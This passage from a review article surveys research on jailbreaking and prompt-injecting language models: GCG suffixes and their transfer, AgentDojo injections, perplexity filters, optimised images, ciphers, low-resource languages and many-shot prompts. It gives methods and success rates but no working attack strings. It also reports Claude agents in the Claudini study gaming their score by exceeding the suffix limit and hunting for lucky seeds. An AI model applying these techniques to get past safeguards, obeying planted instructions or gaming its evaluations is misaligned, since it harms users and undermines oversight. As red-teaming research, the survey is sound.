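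On GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was 4.0% as judged by GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack in this way, and suggest that their losses are harder to minimise. Their experiment can't establish this, because the three models come from three different developers and the largest also reasons before answering. The search was also small. It tried 20,000 candidates (200 steps of 100), compared with 256,000 in the standard setting of Zou and colleagues, so a larger model may just need a longer search.

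The type of request also affected the result. GPT-4o judged 12.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers harmful when the requests were for malicious code, such as a script to delete a server's audit logs. Tan and colleagues think the model's reasoning is worse at recognising harmful intent in programming tasks. If so, a test limited to AdvBench would miss some of the remaining weakness.

### Planted instructions on newer systems

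The most direct recent evidence about transfer to frontier models concerns a related attack, prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in an email, document or web page, and an AI agent working for the user reads and follows it. The instruction may be ordinary, such as sending a message, but the agent should not follow it because it comes from the third party rather than the user.

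In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) of ETH Zurich adapted GCG to attacks on agents. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which agents handle office files and email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. In each of the four environments, they paired each of five ordinary user tasks with each of four malicious ones, for 80 pairs in all. After each run, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the malicious task, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion of the text.

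The search optimised 15 tokens on either side of the planted instruction. Hofer and colleagues ran it four times for each task and tried every result six times. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, text optimised for a particular task succeeded 23.0% of the time, and a universal version 24.1%. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which another model writes the planted text, succeeded about twice as often on Qwen3-4B without using its weights. Its success rate on GPT-5 was 4.7%.

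For 20 task pairs, the attacks that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B were sent unchanged to seven other models.

| Target model | Text for one task | Universal text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | under 2% | under 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | under 2% | under 2% |
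| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Size alone can't explain this pattern. The largest Qwen models have almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model, and the attacks still worked on them roughly a quarter of the time. The attacks nearly always failed on GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI sells as a smaller model than GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training between model families are the main barrier to transfer.

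Some of the success within the Qwen family may have little to do with the optimised text. A planted instruction with no optimised text worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in the Slack environment and 20% in banking, though almost never in the other two environments. The transfer figures are not adjusted for this baseline.

Two differences may explain why the Qwen result seems to contradict the failure of transfer between the two Llama-2 chat models. Hofer and colleagues selected attacks that had worked on the source model, whereas many of the suffixes that Meade and colleagues tested had failed on theirs. The Llama-2 suffixes also had to overcome training to refuse harmful requests, but an agent that reads a planted request to send an email has usually not been trained to refuse to send emails.

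For the same reason, the low rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't measure jailbreak transfer. An injection has to make the agent call the right tool with the right details, which is harder than getting a model to write a harmful paragraph. GPT-5 often replied to the user with a clarifying question, which stopped the attack. Hofer and colleagues also optimised on a single source model and say using several might improve transfer, as it had for Zou and colleagues on Claude 1.

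Another of their experiments raises doubts about whether the gradient helps. When they replaced GCG's gradient-guided shortlist with random tokens, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B in two of the environments, compared with about 25% for the standard version. Most of the attack's success there seems to have come from testing candidates and keeping the best one.

### Fredrikson's account

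In September 2026, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who also runs the AI security company Gray Swan, discussed these attacks on a podcast. According to CyberScoop's summary, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, he explained "jailbreaks found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems". The summary doesn't cite a study, but Fredrikson co-wrote the GCG paper, which reported this kind of transfer, so he was most likely referring to its 2023 results.

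The account is accurate for GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, less accurate for GPT-4, and wrong for Claude 2. It describes later systems less well. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 in 2024 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Hofer and colleagues cite a 2026 public red-teaming competition in which 95 prompt injections that had succeeded against a Qwen model failed on every closed model tested.

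Hofer and colleagues cite two methods from 2026 that seem to do better than GCG. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard use a gradient-free search and report transfer to closed models. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr use reinforcement learning to train a model that generates suffixes for prompt injection, and report high success on several frontier models. The failures in the ETH Zurich study are therefore evidence about suffixes that GCG finds on one small model, and don't show that optimised text in general cannot transfer.

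### Filters for unnatural text

Even a suffix that would work on the model may never reach it. GCG's output looks so unlike ordinary writing that a simple filter can detect it. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of *n* tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/*n*) ∑ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter within weeks of the GCG paper. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so that none of the plain requests would trigger it. Across five open models, at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes got through. A second version checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so that a long normal passage could not hide a short strange one, and it caught every prompt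 with a GCG suffix.

The first version of the filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the second flagged about 9%. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to block outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead. Real users also paste in code, tables and badly typed notes, which could make false flags more common.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss and search for a suffix that is both effective and natural. When Jain and colleagues tried this with a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. They concluded that the optimisers of 2023 could not meet both goals, but left open whether better ones could.

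Later methods have found more natural suffixes. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's, and filters tuned to catch GCG miss them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

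When a suffix fails to transfer to a closed system, outsiders can't tell whether the developer trained the model against suffixes or filtered the input, because they would see the same refusal either way. Meade and colleagues left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their main analysis for this reason.

### Better optimisers for attackers with the weights

When the attacker has the target's weights, these transfer problems don't arise, and suffix attacks have become stronger since 2023. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI coding agents more than 30 published attack algorithms, their results and a fixed computing budget, and told them to invent a better algorithm. The agents wrote a new algorithm (not the jailbreaks themselves), tested it, looked at the score and tried again, typically about 100 times.

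One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reads a message and decides whether it breaks a safety policy. The suffix had to make the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful request as safe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing algorithm succeeded 48% of the time. Two runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. These rates are only for getting past the filter, and an attacker would still need the model behind it to answer.

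That result also casts doubt on the idea that GCG-style attacks lose their effectiveness at 20 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues set GPT-OSS-20B a different task, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but an extensive search can clearly find working suffixes for a model of that size.

The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model that its developers had specifically trained to ignore planted instructions. The agents developed their algorithms only on three unrelated 7B models, by trying to make each model output a random string of tokens. The researchers then ran the finished algorithms on the 70B model to make it print one chosen word instead of its answer. The best of these succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after careful tuning.

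The algorithm transferred from the small models to the large one, but finding each suffix still required a new search on the large model's weights. Small open models are therefore a reasonable place to develop attack methods, even if the suffixes found on them don't work on other models.

The improvements came mostly from combining published ideas and tuning their settings. In a separate comparison, Claude did far worse when it started with GCG alone than with the full library. The agents also tried to game the score. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random seeds. This lowered the training loss but did not help on new requests. *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, and recommends such attacks as a minimum test for any new defence.

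Despite these numbers, suffixes are a less important threat to an ordinary open-weight chat model, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away instead, as Jain and colleagues pointed out in 2023. The attack matters more when a company uses a published model as its filter. An attacker can download that model, optimise a suffix on the copy and send it to the company's system.

Improved forms of GCG still work as white-box attacks. Transfer to closed systems worked on several leading models in 2023, though barely on Claude 2, and mostly failed in later tests. This decline comes closest to the "patched" outcome, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of it was a deliberate fix. It is less clear whether the suffixes printed in 2023 still work, because researchers who retest GCG generally run the search again instead of reusing the old strings.

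The explanation for why suffixes work has held up better than the explanation for why they transfer. Optimising a suffix to make an agreeing reply likely is still effective, and Hofer and colleagues found that it worked better for prompt injection than aiming directly at the harmful tool call. The Qwen results support the idea that suffixes transfer between related models, but the Llama-2 results count against it. If the idea is right, an attacker's best sources would be open models from the same developer as the closed target, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Google's Gemma. Hofer and colleagues used neither as a source in their seven-model test.

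## Images optimised on open models

The kind of search behind GCG is easier on images because pixels can change gradually. In 2023, as developers began adding image input to language models, several research groups showed that optimised images could reliably jailbreak open models. The groups expected larger systems to have the same weakness, but images optimised on open models have so far rarely jailbroken closed ones.

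A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. In the most common design, a vision encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into the same form as the language model's word inputs. An attacker who has the weights of all three parts can calculate how changing each pixel affects the probability of a chosen reply.

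### The 2023 attacks

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, first tested Vicuna with text attacks that predate GCG, and these produced toxic text at most 8% of the time. They then optimised images against three open vision-language models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, and succeeded every time. This was an easy test, because any output containing a chosen toxic phrase counted as a success, whether or not it would help anyone do harm.

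"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" could not test its image attacks on GPT-4 because the model's image input was not yet public. The paper nevertheless called the attacks "directly applicable to triggering other bad behaviors in larger and more capable systems". It also conjectured that better text attacks would break text-only models, which the GCG attack soon confirmed.

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) showed that a single image can jailbreak a model across many requests. They optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4 likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, and it also made the model comply with requests on different subjects. Compliance rose from 26% to 79% for attacks on social groups, from 49% to 91% for disinformation and from 50% to 84% for violence and crime. MiniGPT-4's refusals were weak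 to begin with, since it complied with half of the violence and crime requests when shown an ordinary picture. But the method also worked on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, which had much stronger safety training.

Qi and colleagues also tested the images on models other than the one they were optimised on, but on these they measured only how often a model continued a provocative text with something toxic. Images optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised that rate from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, and from 9% to 18% on LLaVA. Both increases are for the best of four images. The researchers expected frontier models to become harder to safeguard as they took on more kinds of input.

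Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat. Their best images jailbroke it for 92% of requests, compared with 4% for an unmodified photograph and 82% for a GCG suffix. The changes to the photograph were barely visible, since no colour value moved by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

Bailey and colleagues tested transfer with a different attack, in which the image had to make the model output one exact sentence, a harder goal than a jailbreak. The attack never worked on a model that the image had not been optimised on, even when they optimised one image on two models together and tried it on a third. The sentence did become somewhat more likely on the third model, so they hoped that using more source models would help and thought closed models might have similar weaknesses.

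### A large test on open models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They optimised images against 30 of the models individually and against three groups of eight. They varied the vision encoder, the language model, the starting image and the harmful text that each image was optimised to make likely. They used Claude 3 Opus to judge whether the answers were both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

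Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 steps. Optimising an image on eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it on one, and the image jailbroke all eight. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with an attacked model.

The researchers then looked for conditions that would make transfer easier. They tested four models that started from identical weights and differed only in whether their training included extra data. An image made on one model raised the harmfulness score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the source model was 87.5%. An image also partly worked on later versions of the same model, but the effect faded with further training. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared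 with about 30% without any attack.

One small change in training stopped transfer completely. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Images optimised on a model trained together from the start failed on an otherwise identical model whose projector was first trained alone. Apart from that case, images optimised on eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as a direct attack. An attacker would rarely have eight models that closely related to a closed commercial model.

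Niu and colleagues had earlier reported that these images transferred successfully between open models, but Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this. Niu's team scored answers by keyword and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer's team sent one of the published examples to the same target model without the image, they got nearly the same answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open models, and said explicitly that they were not claiming transferable images don't exist. They cite work by Chen and colleagues that included a closed system of the time, GPT-4V (GPT-4 with image input), and confirmed that the attacks from Qi's and Bailey's teams transferred poorly.

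### Why the images don't carry over

One possible reason is that images give the optimiser too much freedom. Schaeffer and colleagues used images of 512 by 512 pixels, of which there are roughly 10^1,900,000, whereas a 20-token suffix allows at most about 10^100 strings. With so many options, the search can always find an image that exploits quirks of the attacked models, even eight at once, without exploiting anything that other models share.

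Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer another explanation, based on where an attack acts. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into an internal representation *φ*(*x*) and reads its output from that with weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*)

A second network can compute the same function with its internal representation rotated by a matrix *Q*. Any change to the input then affects both networks' outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same *δ* to each internal representation, the first network's output changes by *w* · *δ* and the second's by *w* · (*Qδ*). For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an effect on the second that averages zero. The typical size of that effect is √(2/(π*H*)) of the effect on the first network, or about 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions.

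Gupta and colleagues argue that image attacks fail to transfer between models because an image behaves more like a direct change to the language model's internal state than like text, which is its real input. They reason that each projector delivers pictures in its own format, and they found that no two of the models they compared represented the same pictures similarly just after the projector. When they skipped the projector and optimised the vectors that the language model receives, the attack transferred.

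They also ran GCG on pairs of models from the collection that Schaeffer's team had mainly used. The text suffixes transferred to other models with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. These models were therefore not especially resistant to transferred attacks in general, which supports the idea that the image channel makes the difference. However, the rotation argument is an idealisation, and the experiments covered only models with a separate projector.

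### Attempts on closed models

Two later methods try to make the images less specific to the model they were optimised on. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary optimised images depend on fine, high-frequency detail and stop working after tiny changes to the model's weights. Their method penalises both. They made images on LLaVA-1.5, a 7B model, and tried up to 100 per request.

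*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single image made on a 7B Qwen model. During the search, the researchers randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded replies close in meaning to the target, whereas earlier methods required the exact words.

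| Closed target | Source of images | Success without attack | Success with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Lin and colleagues | – | 1–3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Lin and colleagues | – | 1–5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lin and colleagues | – | 6–19% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Cui and colleagues | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Cui and colleagues | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Cui and colleagues | 6% | 16% |

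The ranges in the upper half cover three sets of 100 requests. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% over ordinary optimised images on these models, but a rise from 1% to 2% counts as a 100% improvement and means one more successful request. Their main comparison has no control with an ordinary picture, so the model may have answered some of the successful requests anyway. This matters most for Gemini's 19%, which comes from a set where each request already has a related harmful picture.

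The same problem affects their higher rates on older open models. Ordinary optimised images got one version of LLaVA to give harmful answers to 35% of AdvBench requests in up to 100 tries. Cui and colleagues, using a different judge, found that the same model answered 21% of AdvBench requests in a single try with no attack.

The results in the lower half of the table are the best evidence for transfer to closed models, but all three targets were small, cheap models, not their developers' best. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid a ban by the providers, and the percentages suggest that they sent only about 50 requests to each model. If so, the attack added five to seven successes per model. They also reworded each request to ask for a list of steps and a set opening phrase, which is a mild jailbreak in itself. They don't report how well this wording worked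 on the closed models without the image.

They did run that control on open models, and there the image clearly helped. Across four models other than the source, the wording alone succeeded on about 25% of AdvBench requests. Adding an image optimised without the pixel restrictions raised this only to 30%, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted. The full method, with those restrictions, reached 58%. Transfer between independently trained open models is therefore possible, and the improvement from restricting the image fits the idea that the earlier searches were not restricted enough.

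### Misread pictures and readable text

Other research reports much higher success on closed models, but with the different goal of making the model misdescribe a picture. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a CLIP model to make images that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet misidentified. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of about 67% on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, judged by how poorly the caption matched the image. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports 84.3% on Grok for its best method.

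These attacks have practical consequences. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), altered images led AI agents to ignore price limits. Images optimised on one open model worked on GPT-4o 13–16% of the time, and images optimised on two worked 41% of the time. But none of these attacks has to overcome a refusal, and a model that misidentifies an animal in an image will still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

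Attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture probably transfer better because many vision encoders learn similar features, so one altered picture can mislead several of them. In a preliminary test for *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder and 39% on InternViT, a different type of encoder. Bailey and colleagues drew much the same distinction in 2023, between changing what a picture seems to show and hiding instructions in it.

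Readable text in an image is also a separate case. In FigStep, a method by Gong and colleagues, the attacker writes the start of a list on a picture and asks the model to complete it. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or any optimisation, only a new picture for each request. On five open models, Cui and colleagues measured an average success rate of 67% for FigStep and 71% for their own image. The model simply reads the words in a FigStep picture, so FigStep's success doesn't show whether optimised noise transfers.

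The boundary is less clear for the images that transfer best. Cui and colleagues found that their restrictions made letter-like shapes appear, and suggest that these shapes work across models because so many models learn to read text in pictures. If they are right, optimised images transfer better the more they resemble readable text.

### How far the 2023 findings extend

On transfer, optimised images fit the outcome "never worked beyond weak models" better than role play or text suffixes do. GCG suffixes jailbroke leading commercial models when they were new, and nobody has shown anything comparable for optimised images. The images from 2023 presumably still work on saved copies of the models they were made on. The method works on open models generally when the attacker has the weights, and the improved version also works on some open models that the attacker did not use to make the images.

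The attack also broke models built on Llama-2-Chat, which resisted most transferred suffixes. The attacker's access to the weights mattered more than the strength of the target's safety training. Nobody outside the companies can optimise an image on the weights of GPT-5 or Claude, so the prediction that larger systems have the same weakness remains untested. Low transfer rates are not evidence that these models would withstand a direct attack. Wherever researchers could test it, the 2023 explanation that images are easy to attack because pixel values can change smoothly has held up.

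A convincing counterexample would be an image optimised only on open models that makes a current frontier system give seriously harmful answers much more often than an ordinary picture does with the same text. Transfer could improve if attackers use larger source models, which helped in tests by Cui and colleagues. It could also improve if the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models grow, a possibility that Gupta and colleagues raise. Companies that build products on a lightly modified open model are already more exposed, because an attacker can download a model very similar to the target.

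## Encoded requests and many-shot prompts

Suffixes and images optimised on small open models often failed on larger ones, but larger models can be more vulnerable to some other attacks. A small model may give no harmful answer to a request in cipher simply because it can't read the cipher. Its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) may also be too short for a many-shot prompt, which contains hundreds of examples. Tests on such a model can therefore understate how vulnerable a stronger one is.

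### Ciphers that GPT-3.5 could not use

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) held conversations in cipher with the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described a cipher to the model, showed it three encoded examples of harmful answers and sent an encoded question. Human reviewers counted how many of 50 replies per cipher were natural and relevant. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge how many replies to the full set of questions about crime were unsafe.

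| Cipher | GPT-3.5, relevant | GPT-3.5, unsafe | GPT-4, relevant | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar (shifts each letter along the alphabet) | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII (a number for each letter) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |

Neither model gave an unsafe answer when the researchers asked the questions plainly. When they encoded the questions in ASCII, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers much less often than GPT-4, but it gave a relevant reply only about half the time. Dividing each model's rate of unsafe answers by its rate of relevant replies suggests that roughly three quarters of GPT-3.5's relevant replies were unsafe, compared with about two thirds of GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 seems to have given fewer unsafe answers because it was worse at using the code, not because it was better at refusing.

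Being able to read a cipher did not make every model vulnerable. Claude 2 gave relevant replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none of them was unsafe. The 70B Llama 2 chat model was safe only because it couldn't give relevant replies in ASCII at all. Counting only harmful answers would give zero for both models and hide this difference.

The attack also depended on the three harmful examples in its prompt. When Yuan, Jiao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers fell from 68.3% to 2.0% with ASCII and from 73.4% to 25.6% with the Caesar cipher. Another version kept the harmful examples and claimed to use a code, but was written in plain language. It got unsafe answers from GPT-4 70.9% of the time. Much of the attack's success therefore came from showing the model examples of compliance, and many-shot prompts later used far more of them.

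### Little-used languages

A language with little text online can work much like a cipher, because a model may understand it but have had little refusal training in it. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench instructions into 12 languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to under 1% of the English originals, 53% of the Zulu versions and 43% of the Scots Gaelic ones. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded on 79% of them, compared with 11% using Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi.

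Requests in Hmong succeeded only 29% of the time, but GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of them. Most of its replies were unclear, for example because it translated the request instead of answering it. Of the clear replies, about 86% were harmful, compared with 76% in Zulu. GPT-4 seemed safer in Hmong because either the model or the translation software handled the language badly.

Yong and colleagues also retried Base64, which had elicited harmful answers from GPT-4 for 34% of requests in the study by Wei and colleagues. In the later study, GPT-4 refused 99.6% of the Base64 requests. The two studies used different requests, but a change this large suggests that OpenAI had trained the model against Base64 or filtered it, as Yong and colleagues suspected.

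Translation has since lost most of its effect too. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 with 47 requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, and its highest rate was 17.4%, or about eight requests, in isiZulu. The sample is small and the models were no longer the newest, but these rates are far below GPT-4's 53% in Zulu.

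The gap between languages persists. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study of 12 Indic languages in which safety training consistently worked less well in languages with less available text.

Marx and Dunaiski had much more success with jailbreaks spread over several messages, but translation weakened these attacks. The average success rate was 73% in English and 49% in isiZulu. Native speakers raised the isiZulu rate to 62%, and the researchers concluded that translation quality was the critical factor. But human testers also raised the English rate, to 88%, without any translation, so at least some of the improvement probably came from testers adapting the conversation to the model's replies.

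### Random ciphers and the rise and fall of success

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues also tried ciphers they made up by randomly scrambling the alphabet. These failed even with more than ten examples. The researchers concluded that models could use only letter ciphers that were in their pretraining data, but this conclusion was overturned about a year later.

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, taught models random ciphers within the prompt. Each cipher was a bijection, a one-to-one mapping from letters to other letters or numbers. Each prompt contained a series of translated examples, followed by a harmful request in the cipher. If one cipher failed, the attacker could generate another. The table shows success rates on 320 HarmBench requests. People checked every answer that an automated judge had marked as harmful.

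| Target model | Random ciphers | Tries per request | Any of 11 older encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 36 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 28.1% |

The random ciphers had an advantage because they had more tries than the attacks they were compared with. Repeated tries more than doubled their success rate on every model, but even with a single try they beat those attacks on most models.

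The researchers then varied how many letters the cipher changed. When it changed only a few, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini understood the request and refused it. When it changed nearly all of them, both models produced gibberish. The attack worked best in between, where the models could use the cipher but often failed to refuse.

The same pattern can appear when the cipher stays the same and the models improve. A weak model can't read the cipher, a better one reads it and complies, and a still better one reads it and refuses. With Base64, GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read the requests, GPT-4 sometimes complied, and a later GPT-4 snapshot almost always refused, though that last change probably came from a patch. In the table, the older encodings worked less well on the more capable Claude models but better on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. A researcher who sees a low success rate therefore needs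 to know whether the model refused or failed to understand the request.

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that random ciphers jailbreak more capable models more severely. Their main results don't clearly show this. GPT-4o was harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o mini despite more tries, and Claude 3 Opus was slightly harder than Claude 3 Haiku. The claim rests mostly on a comparison with 35 requests and six tries per request. Their evidence better supports a weaker claim, that an attacker can use harder ciphers as models become able to learn them.

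They argue that the attack works by computational overload, with translation taking up so much of the model's limited computation that it becomes worse at recognising harm. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell as the ciphers became harder. This shows that the ciphers impair the model in general, but not that the impairment stops it refusing. Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation could also explain the result, because refusal training is unlikely to cover random ciphers. The overload explanation fits the Gemini models poorly, since the attack kept working better on them as the ciphers got easier.

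A filter can have the same weakness as the model it protects. When Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet screen the inputs and outputs of another copy, the attack's success rate fell by only about 10 percentage points. Wei and colleagues had argued that safety mechanisms must be as capable as the model, but equal capability was not enough in this case.

### Reasoning models and puzzles

Reasoning could help an attacker by making the model better at decoding requests. It could also hurt the attacker, because the model can write out the decoded request before deciding whether to answer.

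*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) tested reasoning models with several ciphers stacked on top of each other. With single ciphers, OpenAI's o4-mini recovered over 97% of the text for every cipher except Vigenère, where it recovered 45%. Of 1,583 harmful prompts, 81% jailbroke o4-mini in at least one cipher, but only 30% did so in three or more. Success with randomly chosen stacks began to fall at four ciphers, and at six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recover only about half of the requests. Reasoning models could handle harder codes, but the attack still stopped working beyond a certain complexity.

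An attack called Mousetrap similarly hides a request in a puzzle, giving the model steps for reconstructing the request and then asking it to respond. Fang and colleagues found that Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, which resisted most of their 30 attacks, although attacks based on disguised text averaged only 26% on GPT-5.1. Mousetrap also succeeded every time on GPT-3.5, so a puzzle that includes its own solution steps may not require a very capable model.

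*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports the most recent test of random ciphers. The test used only five samples per setting, which is enough to show that an attack is possible but too few to estimate how often it works.

| Target model | Result with a random cipher |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | No success, mostly gibberish |
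| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 5, with little detail and often incomplete |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 5, or 5 of 5 when combined with a known conversational attack |

Rivasseau concludes that the first three models were not capable enough to be vulnerable. That is plausible for this version of the attack, but Huang and colleagues had jailbroken GPT-4o and even Claude 3 Haiku with random ciphers two years earlier. The gibberish may be due as much to how the prompt taught the cipher as to the models' limits. If an attack fails because it is too hard for a weak model, an easier version might still succeed.

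All of these successes came with reasoning switched off. With it on, according to Rivasseau, the models decoded the request into English and the cipher alone no longer got past their safety training. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, does not let users switch reasoning off, so Rivasseau expects it to be mostly immune. The o4-mini results are a reason for caution, because that model also reasons but often recovered a harmful request and answered it.

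Current models still differ in how well they decode ciphers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Testing those four ciphers only on Haiku 4.5 would reveal little about whether Opus 4.5 would refuse requests written in them.

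Even so, the best-defended systems of mid-2026 did well against public techniques of this kind. Timm and colleagues included encodings among the 67 techniques they combined and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Hundreds of examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and it is also how models learn a random cipher. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used it to teach models to comply with harmful requests. The prompt contains a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the real request. Each question and answer is one example, or "shot".

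On Claude 2.0, the many-shot attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. For requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, the success rate was still climbing when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were also enough to change the behaviour of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, though that comparison used an easier test, with yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

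Context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023, which made the many-shot attack practical. Llama 2's window was still 4,096 tokens, so the researchers could not test it with as many examples as models with longer windows. Here too, a model can be safe from the full attack only because it lacks an ability, in this case the ability to read a long enough prompt.

An attacker does not need to know the answer to the real request. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception.

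### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured the probability *P*ₙ that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after *n* examples. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

−E[log *P*ₙ] = *C* *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

A lower value on the left means the harmful answer is more likely. *C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how quickly the model learns from the examples, and *K* is the limit below which the value cannot fall, however many examples are added. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0 for a single request.

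| Examples | −log *P*ₙ | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

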